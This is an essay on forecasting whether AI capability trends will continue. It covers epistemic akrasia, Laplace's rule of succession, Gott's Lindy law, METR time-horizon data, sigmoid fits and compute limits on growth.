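Calling a claim a working assumption is an evasion when people wanted to know what would happen. If an analyst tells investors that a company's revenue will reach $200 billion next spring, they will assume she believes it. If revenue falls short and she says the figure was only a planning assumption, she is changing her claim after seeing the result. A sceptic does the same if she announces that AI progress will stop in 2027 and, when it continues, calls her statement a working hypothesis.

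### A forecast against one's own evidence

Some forecasters say, "My evidence supports continuation, but the trend will stop." Both halves can be true, since evidence can mislead, but it is odd to say this about one's own evidence. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio gives a similar example in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*: "It is raining, but it is irrational for me to believe that."

Philosophers call it epistemic akrasia when a person believes a claim that she judges her evidence doesn't support. Akrasia is Greek for weakness of will, and an ordinary case is a person who judges that she should stop drinking but orders another glass.

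The oddness disappears when someone else speaks. The neighbour who knew that the café was about to close could say of a regular customer, "His evidence suggests the café will open on Monday, but it won't." If the customer said the same about his own evidence, he would be describing the same facts, but something would have gone wrong. The fault must therefore lie in the combination of attitudes that one person holds.

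In his theory of such faults, Worsnip distinguishes substantive rationality, which requires people to respond correctly to their evidence and other reasons, from structural rationality, which requires their attitudes to fit together. Someone who denies climate change despite knowing what the experts say is substantively irrational. She may still be structurally rational if her beliefs are consistent and she wrongly thinks the evidence supports her view. Someone who believes something while judging that she lacks good evidence for it is structurally irrational.

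Jonathan Way describes Worsnip's test for these faults in a 2022 review of Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*. Attitudes are incoherent if part of having them is being disposed to give up at least one when aware of them all at once. Someone who notices that she is predicting a stop against what she takes to be her evidence will normally either look for a reason to expect the stop or drop the prediction.

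The case is less clear when the hazard forecaster considers her 23 beliefs together. Worsnip thinks preface cases are plausibly conflicts between the two kinds of rationality, in which the evidence supports each belief but structural rationality forbids the whole set. He regrets that he has found no way to decide which requirement should take priority. But he doesn't think structural rationality requires closure. Way suspects that Worsnip's test does require it in simple cases, since it is hard to imagine someone who has in mind both p and "if p, then q" and isn't at all disposed to believe q. I doubt the pressure is very strong for the hazard forecaster. She can explain why she holds all 23 beliefs, and giving up any one would leave her no better informed.

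### Can it be reasonable to believe against one's evidence?

The philosopher Sophie Horowitz gave an influential argument against epistemic akrasia in 2014. Someone who believes that a trend will stop, and also that her evidence supports its continuation, can conclude that her evidence must be misleading. She can even congratulate herself on not having followed it, since it would have led her to a false belief. But her only reason to think the evidence is misleading is the forecast it counts against, and anyone could dismiss any evidence in the same way.

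Her betting would be just as strange. If she believes the trend will stop, she should be happy to bet at even odds that it will, even though, by her own account, her evidence makes this a bad bet.

Lasonen-Aarnio defends some akratic beliefs, and her argument depends on cases where people have misleading evidence about what their evidence supports. Suppose an analyst correctly works out that everything she knows makes a break in the trend very likely. Two respected statisticians then wrongly tell her that she has misread her data. She may now have good evidence both that the trend will break and that her evidence doesn't support a break. According to evidentialism, the view that people should believe what their evidence makes likely, she should then believe both.

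One reply is that the statisticians' opinion should also make her less confident of the break. Lasonen-Aarnio answers that a rule that included this would face a similar problem. Suppose people may believe a claim only if it is likely on their evidence and there is at most a 50% chance that it isn't likely on that evidence. The analyst might satisfy this rule, because the chance is really 30%. But she might also have misleading evidence that makes it 95% likely that she fails the second condition. The rule would then allow her to believe both that the trend will break and that the rule forbids her to believe this.

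She concludes that akratic beliefs can fully fit the evidence, but that they usually come from a bad disposition. A person who ignores her own conclusions about her evidence will go wrong in most cases, even if she is right in an unusual one. In *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022), David Christensen similarly holds that such beliefs are sometimes rational, and that the typical ones are irrational for a deeper reason than akrasia itself.

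Worsnip accepts that evidence and coherence can conflict in such cases. He once thought that nothing could settle the conflict, but now argues that coherence should come first when misleading evidence about one's evidence causes it. Knoks (2021) describes the same puzzle in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic* as a conflict between two widely accepted requirements, to follow the total evidence and to keep one's beliefs in line with one's opinions about them.

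For most forecasts it doesn't matter who is right, because the defenders' cases depend on something unusual, such as the mistaken statisticians. A forecaster who judges that everything she knows supports continuation, but predicts a stop anyway, normally has no such excuse. Either she has misjudged her evidence or her evidence doesn't support her forecast, and a critic can tell that she has made a mistake without knowing which.

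### Which evidence the forecaster means

The charge of akrasia holds, apart from the unusual cases, when the forecaster uses "my evidence" to mean everything she knows that bears on the question. It fails if she means one data series, because she may know other things that outweigh the series. People discussing AI charts often say "the evidence" or "the data" without making clear which they mean.

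"Supports" is also ambiguous. Evidence can support a claim by making it likely, or just by making it more likely than before. If a new measurement raises a forecaster's probability of continuation from 20% to 40%, she can say the measurement supports continuation and still expect the trend to stop.

Suppose two sceptics look at METR's chart. The first says, "These data point to more doublings, but developers can't keep expanding reinforcement learning this fast, so growth will slow in 2027." The second says, "Everything we know about AI points to more doublings, but progress will stall in 2027."

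The first sceptic's argument is much like the one in the LessWrong post for a slowdown in the growth of time horizons. She says what one series indicates, then adds a claim about reinforcement learning from outside it. If that claim is right, her total evidence may favour a slowdown. Her forecast may be badly supported if the claim is wrong, but she still isn't akratic, because she believes what she takes her total evidence to show. Critics should therefore challenge her on computing budgets rather than accuse her of inconsistency.

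The second sceptic has no basis for her forecast, because she has already counted everything she knows in favour of continuation. She can't appeal to the preface paradox, which depends on a long list of small risks, because she has only one forecast and one judgement about her evidence. She could call the wall only a planning assumption, but then she should stop telling people it will happen.

She might also reply that experts have often failed to see limits coming, so she doesn't trust what everyone knows about AI. That would be a reason to expect a slowdown, but it would also be part of her evidence, so not everything she knows would point to more doublings. She was quite likely exaggerating and has some reason of this kind in mind. A critic can find out by asking whether she thinks the trend is more likely to continue than to slow, given all her evidence, including that reason. If she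 says yes, she should withdraw the forecast. If she says no, she isn't akratic, but she still has to explain why the slowdown should come in 2027.

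## How long a trend should be expected to last

The hazard forecaster's 10% a year was coherent but had no basis. She lacked a default, the forecast that suits someone who has the record of a trend but knows nothing about what drives it. Mathematicians have been proposing defaults for more than two hundred years. If one of them is right, a forecaster who departs from it for no reason is making some kind of mistake.

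### Laplace's rule of succession

The best-known default comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to fail to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes his model. An urn holds an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and every ball so far has been white. Laplace assumed that before the first draw, every proportion of white balls was equally likely. The chance of n white balls in a row is then 1/(n + 1), which is the average of pⁿ over all proportions p from 0 to 1. Dividing one such chance by another gives

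P(next m balls are white, after n white balls) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, if a quantity has doubled every year for seven years, the chance that it doubles again the next year is 8/9, or 89%. The chance that it doubles in all of the next seven years is 8/15, or 53%. If the chance of the trend ending stayed at one in nine each year, that figure would be only 44%. Laplace's figure is higher because each doubling makes the next one more likely, raising the chance from 8/9 to 9/10 to 10/11.

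De Finetti showed that a forecaster needn't believe that a trend has a fixed chance of continuing. She only has to judge the years exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence of successes and failures depends on how many there are of each and not on their order. He proved that anyone who judges an endless sequence exchangeable must give it the same probabilities as someone drawing from an urn of unknown mixture. She may have any opinion about the mixture, but she gets Laplace's numbers only if she starts by treating all proportions as equally likely. Zabell (1989), who traces this work from the philosopher W. E. Johnson to de Finetti, notes that Laplace's rule also has a finite version, so she doesn't have to imagine a trend that could go on forever.

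Forecasters who name a year for a break, such as 2028, reject exchangeability, because it treats 2028 like 2024 and they think something will have changed by then. Exchangeability also fits trends badly, because a break is a lasting change. It makes a flat year followed by six doublings, which is a trend that started late, as probable as the more familiar history of six doublings followed by a flat year. The rule of succession can still describe the wait for the first break, if the chance of a break is unknown but the same every year.

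Laplace's rule has another flaw when people apply it to time, because the result depends on how they divide the time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of being quiet, while her assistant counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. For the seven-year trend, the chance of seven more years is 67% with one long trial, 53% with yearly trials and 50.3% with monthly ones.

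The answers differ because the starting assumptions do. Before seeing any data, someone who counts in years gives the trend a 1/8 chance of lasting seven years, and someone who counts in months gives it 1/85. Sevilla and Erdil recommend the value that the rule approaches as the trials get shorter. For a trend of age a, the chance of at least t more years is then

P(at least t more years) = a/(a + t)

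### A random moment in a trend's life

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) reached the same formula by another route in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. Astronomers have done well by assuming that people don't occupy a special place in the universe, since there are few special places and many ordinary ones. Gott assumed the same about time. If someone observes a thing at no special moment in its life, the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A thing that is a years old will last at least t more years if that share is at most a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t).

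Gott first used the argument in 1969, on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. His formula gives a 50% chance that the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell twenty years later.

With this formula, the hazard falls with age. A trend that reaches its eighth year has a 1 in 8 chance of ending that year, and one that reaches its fifteenth has a 1 in 15 chance. In *The Lindy effect*, Cook (2012) contrasts this with people, whose hazard rises as they get older, and with radioactive atoms, whose hazard never changes.

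Ord shows that our estimate of a trend's hazard can fall as the trend ages even if the trend isn't getting sturdier. Suppose a physicist has an atom of an unknown isotope, so its hazard is constant but she doesn't know what it is. Each hour that the atom survives is evidence against the high hazards, so she expects it to last longer and longer although nothing about the atom has changed. The forecaster with a fixed 10% hazard learns nothing from another year of doubling because she was already certain of the hazard, and few people have grounds for that certainty about a trend.

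In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves objects that Gott's argument holds only while a thing's age is unknown. Someone who walks into a two-hour film at a random moment has an even chance of being in its first half. If a neighbour then tells her that it began 90 minutes ago, she knows that 30 minutes remain, whereas Gott's formula would give even odds that it will run for at least another 90 minutes. Once she knows the age, she should rely on what she knows about how long such things last, excluding lifetimes shorter than that age.

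Caves finds that Gott's formula is still right for someone whose initial probability for a total life of T years falls in proportion to 1/T². That distribution has no built-in time scale, so Caves would use the formula only for things with no identifiable time scale. To illustrate this with something that does have one, he collected the ages of 24 dogs in 1999. For each of the six dogs over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not reach twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, but Caves would have won all six bets.

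Gott's own tests came out well, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Of the 44 New York plays running on the day his paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within his 95% range. For the 313 world leaders then in power, Gott reports a success rate of 94.55%. However, he included every play running and every leader in power on one date, however long each had already lasted. Ord shows that for any population, if someone guesses every year that each member will live as long again as it already has, half the guesses will be too low and half too high. This holds even for people, although the guess is terrible for them because it gives a one-month-old baby another month and a seventy-year-old another seventy years.

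### The 22% in Scott Alexander's essay

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this default to challenge people who say that AI will never reach some alarming level. Alexander thinks the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. For example, a good engineer could have worked out that ramjets would reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h. He thinks people who say AI will stop short should offer a model of AI progress, with figures for data centres and algorithms and an account of where existing models go wrong. If they treat AI as a black box instead, he thinks they should explain why they don't use Lindy's law.

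Lindy's law is an older name for Gott's formula. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in May 2026. He therefore expects it to last about seven more years and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%, which is correct under the formula (1 − 7/9 = 2/9).

| Further years | Chance that a seven-year-old trend lasts that long |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% |
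| 2 | 77.8% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 14 | 33.3% |
| 63 | 10% |
| 693 | 1% |

The median of this distribution is seven years. The mean is infinite, because very long lifetimes, though unlikely, add to it without limit. If nothing could last more than another century, the mean would be 19 years, and with a cap of a thousand years it would be 35. A planner who used the mean would therefore be relying on her guess about the cap.

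Alexander, like Mandelbrot, states the law as a claim about how long a process continues "on average". Ord points out that the mean and median remaining life can't both equal the age. If the *mean* always equals the age a, the chance of lasting another t years is (a/(a + t))². A seven-year-old trend would then have a median remaining life of 2.9 years and a 40% chance of ending within two years. That is nearly double Alexander's 22%, which comes from the median version he also uses when he explains the law. Ord thinks people who defend an exact Lindy law need to say which version they mean.

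A sceptic also can't count the whole 22% as the chance of a slowdown. The law concerns how long a trend lasts before it changes shape, so the 22% includes the chance that growth speeds up.

### When the trend began

The formula has only one input, and people can choose its value. Another Alexander essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten, lists landmark discoveries that led to today's language models, and most of them could serve as the trend's starting point.

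| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% |
| 2017, the transformer (the design behind language models) | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% |
| 2022, chatbots | 4 years | 33% |
| 2024, models that reason at length before answering | 2½ years | 44% |

Someone who sees AI as a continuation of the growth in computing power could count sixty years or more and get about 3%.

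Alexander calls his own date somewhat arbitrary, but the choice is less free than it appears from the table, because each date belongs to a different trend. A forecaster asking whether AI will keep improving at all might count from 2010. If she asks whether time horizons will keep doubling about every four months, she should count from around 2024, when that pace began. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which the 2024 speed-up did. For the pace that most alarms people, his rule therefore gives a chance of a break nearer 44% than 22%.

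She can consistently give the fast pace a 56% chance of lasting two more years and progress of some kind a higher chance, because AI could keep improving more slowly after the fast pace ends.

### Where the default goes wrong

The default formula ignores known limits on a trend, so a forecaster who knows of one has to correct for it. If a car has just covered 100 metres and a wall stands 10 metres ahead, nobody should give it even odds of covering another 100. Anthropic's revenue trend was about three years old in spring 2026, so the formula gives it a 40% chance of lasting another four and a half years. If it did, the company's revenue would by then exceed gross world product.

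Unknown limits are harder to deal with. Ord finds that Lindy's law can hold even while a thing is becoming more fragile, as long as its hazard rises no faster than a power of time and the forecaster is unsure of the scale. The law fails if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for old people. The hazard for growth trends may rise this way too, because exponential growth uses up a fixed stock of anything exponentially fast. The law also holds less well over time if the hazard can't fall below some fixed level. An earlier paper by Caves, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, shows how to allow for this with a hazard that falls with age but still depends partly on a known time scale. For AI, that time scale might be the few years it takes to build power stations and chip factories.

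People may also be more likely to notice a trend late in its life, because a trend attracts most attention once it has gone on long enough to be striking. Suppose people only discuss trends that are in the second half of their lives. A seven-year-old trend would then have a 44% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life would be 2⅓ years. This bias is probably real, but it's weaker for AI than for most fashions, because researchers were already extrapolating from larger models in 2020, when Alexander's trend was a year old.

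Critics add that someone who applies the law every day will say a play is half finished on the night it closes. That's true, but she will have said the same on every earlier night. If the play runs for 100 nights, her forecasts of the time left are too short during the first half of the run and too long during the second. A rule that uses only the play's age can't do much better without information about plays.

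One critic of fast AI timelines argued that if the law were true, people could beat the market by buying the shares that had risen most over three years and holding them for another three. Evidence from American shares mostly supports him over periods that long. In 1985 the economists Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler found that the biggest losers of the previous three years later outperformed the biggest winners. Over shorter periods the pattern reverses. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman reported in 1993 that winners over three to twelve months tended to keep winning for some months more.

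However, share prices are a poor model for AI capabilities. If investors expect a company to grow, they bid up its shares today, which removes much of the later rise. Predicting progress on a benchmark doesn't cancel that progress in the same way. Share prices do show that the law doesn't hold for every rising trend, and that someone who knows how a kind of series behaves should use that knowledge.

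Gregory Lewis has suggested that the default should slightly favour an early bend in the trend because, as Karnofsky also argues, exponential growth must reach some ceiling. Lewis says that there are big exceptions and that knowledge of the mechanism usually matters much more, though he isn't sure anyone has such knowledge for AI. A forecaster could express a similar lean by using the mean version of Lindy's law, which gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years. But the argument from ceilings gives little reason to choose that number, because many ceilings are dozens of doublings away and hardly affect the next two years.

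### How past trends have fared

These defaults are for people who know only a trend's age. Records of other trends are a better guide where they exist, though nobody seems to have shown that the lifetimes of exponential trends follow the distribution Lindy's law assumes.

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the economist François Lafond ran one of the most careful tests, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including solar panels, chemicals and computer hardware. Standing at each past year in turn, they estimated a technology's rate of improvement from the previous five years only, projected it up to twenty years ahead, and compared the result with what happened. Their model contains no breaks. Each technology has a fixed average rate, and random shocks push its costs off course. If σ is the typical size of a yearly shock on a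 logarithmic scale and m is the number of yearly changes in the record, then in the simplest version the forecast for τ years ahead has an error variance of

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the rate. With seven years of data, the typical error is 3.5 times as large seven years ahead as one year ahead. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for how good and bad years tend to cluster, the model fitted the errors of thousands of such forecasts well.

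This counts in favour of extrapolation, with wide and widening error bars. But the sample left out technologies whose costs had not clearly improved, which excluded some failed trends. Falling costs are also only one kind of trend. The airspeed record rose for about seventy years and stopped rising in 1976. Under Lindy's law, the chance of a stop within two years would have been about 3%.

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for the opposite kind of surprise by searching nearly forty historical trends for sudden leaps. It found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons, for example, multiplied the energy that a given weight of explosive releases. The group sought out trends that were likely to contain leaps, so leaps are rarer in general than its sample implies. Most of these leaps also aren't breaks in the sense used here unless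 the later growth rate changed as well. Still, they are a reason for forecasts to allow for outcomes above the trend line as well as below it.

The strongest evidence for expecting some slowing comes from business forecasting. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie proposed a damped trend, in which each step of projected growth is a fixed fraction φ of the one before. Damped trends were more accurate on average than the same method without damping in two forecasting competitions, M3 in 2000 (3,003 series) and M4 in 2018 (100,000 series), which used mostly business and economic data.

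A damped forecast can beat the plain trend over many series even if no single series bends gently, because some of them stop growing and the forecaster can't tell which. Suppose φ is 0.9 and a quantity has been doubling every year. Over the next seven years, the damped forecast adds 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, or about 4.7 doublings, while the plain trend adds 7. The hazard forecaster expects exactly the same average number of doublings as the damped forecast if she assumes a 10% yearly hazard and no growth after a break.

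The competitions don't show that a sceptic is right about any particular year. Their series were mostly short-range and economic, few grew like AI capabilities, and damping helped on average across many cases. For solar power and birth rates, official forecasters repeatedly expected a levelling-off that didn't come.

### Who has the burden of proof

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who say the AI trend will stop. One defender of short timelines has argued that anyone who expects AI revenue growth to slow dramatically has to show why. Their critics, like Deutsch, put the burden on whoever extends a trend without explaining its cause. In the LessWrong discussion *All exponentials are eventually s-curves*, one writer complains that a model of growth is inadequate if it leaves out the end of the growth. Another answers that an exponential is a local model, which isn't meant to describe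 the part where the curve flattens.

Courts need a burden of proof because they must reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. A forecaster can give a probability instead, and the further it is from the default, the stronger the evidence she needs. If the trend started in 2019, Lindy's law gives default odds of 2 to 7 that it ends within two years. A sceptic who is 95% sure that it will has odds of 19 to 1, so she needs evidence that is about 67 times as likely if the trend is about to end as if it isn't. For a sceptic who says 30%, that ratio is only 1.5, and a rough argument about computing budgets might be enough.

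The same standard applies to people who expect growth to continue. Lindy's law gives only even odds that the trend will last seven more years. Someone who is 98% sure that it will needs evidence that favours continuation by a factor of 49, which is nearly as much as the confident sceptic needs. The default therefore supports believers in the trend less than Alexander's essay suggests. A sceptic can accept his challenge, choose the black box, and say that the trend is more likely than not to have changed by the end of 2034.

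Whether this helps her depends on the level she thinks AI will never reach. If time horizons stand at 16 hours and double every four months, an alarming level of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, is seven doublings, or 2.3 years, away. The chance that the trend lasts that long is 75% if it began in 2019 and 52% if it began in 2024. Even if the trend breaks earlier, slower growth might still reach that level later. Saying that AI will never reach it is a much stronger claim than saying that AI will reach it later than the trend implies, and Alexander is right that people who make the stronger claim need a model.

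Most forecasters fall between his two options of a full model and a black box. They know a few relevant facts, such as how much money AI developers are spending and how fast they can build data centres. These forecasters can start from a default and adjust it for each fact.

### Is it incoherent to ignore the default?

Subjective Bayesians such as de Finetti hold that probabilities express a person's opinions, which only have to obey the probability axioms and be updated on new evidence. On this view, exchangeability is a judgement that a forecaster may decline to make. If she declines, she can coherently give the trend a 60% chance of ending next year.

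She is incoherent only if she has already accepted assumptions that imply the default. Suppose she says that the years are exchangeable and that she began by treating every chance of success as equally likely. After seven doublings, she must then give an eighth a probability of 8/9, so she contradicts herself if she says 50%. Someone who claims complete ignorance about AI but confidently predicts that progress will stall in 2027 is close to this position, although "complete ignorance" is usually too vague to commit her to those assumptions.

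Objective Bayesians, such as the physicists Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes, require more than coherence. They hold that two people with the same information should give the same probabilities, and that ignorance calls for particular ones. On this view, the person who knows only the record and gives 60% to a break next year has made a mistake, because her evidence doesn't support her probabilities even though they are coherent.

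Objective Bayesians don't agree on the right starting point, and *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* describes one reason. A forecaster can try to express ignorance by treating every probability as equally likely or by treating every value of the odds as equally likely, but these are different assumptions. Jeffreys devised a prior (a set of starting probabilities) that gives the same answers whichever scale she uses. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* adds that Laplace's rule usually overstates the risk of something that has never happened, because it gives the event a 50% chance on the first trial.

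Laplace's rule also assigns zero probability to every future trial succeeding, however long the record of success. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes how the biologist Haldane, and Jeffreys a year later, proposed rules that avoid this. A forecaster gets Haldane's numbers if she puts half her initial confidence in unbroken success and spreads the other half evenly over the possible success rates, as Laplace did.

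| Default, after seven yearly doublings | One more year | Seven more years |
|---|---|---|
| Gott and Lindy | 87.5% | 50% |
| Laplace | 88.9% | 53% |
| Jeffreys's scale-free prior | 93.8% | 71% |
| Haldane | 98.8% | 95% |

Haldane's rule suits laws of nature better than growth. After seven doublings, it gives an 8/9 chance that the quantity will double every year for ever, which no physical quantity can do. The other defaults give the trend a 50% to 71% chance of lasting another seven years, so an objective Bayesian can't say that a forecaster who gives it 60% is wrong. The defaults are closer together for the coming year, and all of them make a 60% chance of a break too high for a forecaster who has only the record to go on.

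A default expectation about how long a trend will last applies only when a forecaster has no other evidence, so she can answer the objection by giving a reason from outside the trend's record, such as a limit on what developers can spend on larger training runs.

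## What a forecast of a break at a named time must supply

In 2011 the econometricians Jennifer Castle, Nicholas Fawcett and David Hendry set out the requirements for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist, and forecasters must have that information when they make the forecast. They also need a kind of model that can use the information, a way to choose and estimate the model before the break, and results accurate enough to be useful.

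The neighbour who knew the café was closing met these conditions, but a regular customer who hadn't heard did not, even though the information existed. Someone could also hear about the closure and still predict that the café would be open, because his forecasting rule counts past Mondays and has no input for the owner's plans.

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry separate the normal forces behind a series from the forces that break it. Past values mostly reflect the normal forces, so a forecaster who has studied only the series may know a lot about how it grows without knowing anything about what would stop that growth.

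### When a driver runs out

A forecaster who names a year should have an argument like this:

1. The trend has kept its pace because some driver kept growing.
2. The driver can't go on growing that fast beyond a certain date.
3. Nothing will replace it in time.
4. So the trend will break by about that date.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them. "Every exponential flattens" supplies none of the premises, because it names no driver. Sceptics who do name a driver often give the first two premises but don't argue for the third.

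The argument also limits how confident a forecaster can be. If she gives each of its three premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is only 51%. The trend might also break for a reason she hasn't thought of. Under Lindy's law, a seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years. If she uses that figure for the cases where her argument fails, her total rises to about 62%. To reach 95% this way, she would have to be about 98% sure of each premise.

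*METR Time Horizons* has an argument of this form, with reinforcement learning as the driver, and its chart includes a path on which horizons return to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. The timing of the slowdown depends on the share of developers' computing budgets that reinforcement learning takes up today. The figures below are invented and assume that a developer expands reinforcement learning tenfold a year while its whole training budget grows fourfold, so the share grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

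| Share of the budget today | Time until reinforcement learning fills the budget |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years |
| 30% | 1.3 years |

After that, reinforcement learning could still grow fourfold a year, along with the budget. If time horizons depended only on reinforcement learning, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.5 months to about 5.8 months. Growth would slow but remain faster than the old pace.

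People outside the companies don't know the share. METR's investigators saw figures for training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) when they examined Anthropic's data in autumn 2026, but Anthropic heavily redacted the published report. An outside forecaster can therefore have a sound argument and still lack the number needed to date the break.

### A date taken from a fitted curve

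Some forecasters get their date from the shape of the trend. One example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), by the Wharton team whose forecast Scott Alexander cited. The paper fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI systems. The curve reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. After that point, the horizon gains fewer minutes each month than the month before.

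Their sigmoid fit the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. These figures only make sense in squared minutes, so the sigmoid was typically off by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of raw minutes. The table shows what three invented misses would cost on each scale.

| System | METR's horizon | Value on a fitted curve | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
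|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 2 minutes | 4 | 35 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 137 minutes | 164 minutes | 729 | 0.07 |

In raw minutes, a 20% miss on GPT-5 counts almost 200 times as much as a sixtyfold miss on GPT-2. Anyone who minimises that error will fit the last few systems closely and largely ignore the earlier ones. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where the same proportional miss counts equally in any year. Ge and his co-authors fitted their sigmoid to raw times and then scored both curves on raw times, which favours the sigmoid because it was fitted on that scale. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two.

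Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data they had fitted them to. Epoch AI used a better method in its April 2026 study of whether AI progress had sped up. It compared how well several curves predicted data left out of the fit.

There is a case for giving recent systems more weight, since they are the best guide to next year, but the estimate of the sigmoid's ceiling, always difficult, then depends on a handful of points. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about an hour and a half, and GPT-5, from August, had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. A sigmoid that passes between them with its inflection point in June must level off between about 3 and 4½ hours.

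Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the same month as the newest system in the paper's data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes. A figure above the curve's ceiling was therefore already public when the paper appeared. The newsletter Understanding AI gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same month as the paper, twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2.

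One estimate for one system is weak evidence. METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5's horizon was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise. The Decoder reports that at 80% success, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. A sceptic who had forecast a break in the 80% horizon would have looked right that month and wrong by April, when the best system reached three hours. Several records in a row above the forecast ceiling would be much stronger evidence against the forecast.

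How much this refutes depends on which of the paper's claims one takes. In places Ge and colleagues write that the data don't support exponential growth at all, and that claim has held up poorly. Elsewhere they say they are not offering a rigorous forecast, consider continued exponential growth plausible, and only want to show how fragile such forecasts are. Their own results support that modest claim. Their second model treats a system's ability as the product of a base part and a reasoning part (reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer). The base part has its inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning part in June 2026, and the overall curve stays close to METR's until about July 2026. The two models therefore put the bend a year apart, though both were fitted to the same data.

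The second model fits less well, with a squared error of 204, but it comes closer to giving a reason for the break. It represents reasoning as a new technology that brought fast gains when developers introduced it and will level off like others before it. This supplies both a driver and a claim that it will run out. Ge and his co-authors leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough will replace it.

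### Compute, money, power and data

Sceptics most often name compute as the driver. Money is one limit on it. If the largest training run cost $1 billion today and the cost tripled every year, a run would cost $243 billion in five years, which even the richest companies would struggle to pay. Chips and electricity are also limits, and forecasters can partly foresee them because chip factories and power stations take years to build. In 2024 Epoch AI examined power, chips, data and the delays inside very large clusters of chips, and concluded that training runs could probably keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. On that estimate, a forecaster who expects physical limits to stop progress in 2027 is several years early, though investors could still stop paying sooner.

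Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker worked out how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They combined this fact with the assumption that spending on compute also leads to better algorithms, since researchers need compute for experiments, and derived that the two growth rates must be proportional. If compute doubled half as often, a four-month doubling time for horizons would become eight months. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they found that AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success about seven years later than if the trend continued.

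This is what a dated forecast should look like, because anyone can check the compute figures and redo the calculation. But the proportionality comes from a period when both series grew steadily, so nobody had seen what happens when one of them changes pace. A partial test came in the autumn of 2026. In its report of 5 November, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If progress can speed up without faster compute growth, it may also slow less than proportionally when compute growth slows. The derivation leaves out this possibility because it assumes that AI systems don't speed up research by themselves.

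Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027. In his essays on scaling, he argues that reinforcement learning brought cheap gains while it was a tiny part of training, and that each further tenfold expansion is now a serious expense. His forecast has a cause and a starting date, but no one can check it without a number for "appreciable".

METR's investigators are among the few outsiders who have looked for these limits inside a company. They found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. They weren't confident in this view, which had changed several times as they learned more. Their finding counts against a forecast that progress will stall in early 2027, but it covers only one company and doesn't extend to 2028.

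### New drivers for old ones

People who expect the trend to continue usually attack the third premise. They describe a pattern in which critics correctly say that a trend's driver has limits. For example, chipmakers can't raise clock speeds any further, or AI developers run short of good text. Then a new driver replaces the old one, and the quantity people care about keeps growing. On this view, each driver follows an S-curve, and the trend is made up of a series of these curves.

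On this view, forecasters overrate obstacles because they can describe an existing obstacle in detail, but not a way round it that nobody has invented yet. A sceptic in 2023 could have explained exactly why larger models would become too expensive, without being able to explain reasoning models.

One critic of fast timelines replied that nothing ensures that a new driver arrives just when the old one fails. The stacked view implies a series of S-curves but doesn't specify how long the flat stretches between them last. For example, each driver might provide six doublings over two years, after which developers would have to wait for the next.

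| Wait between drivers | Average doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
| 1 year | 6 months |
| 18 months | 7 months |
| 3 years | 10 months |

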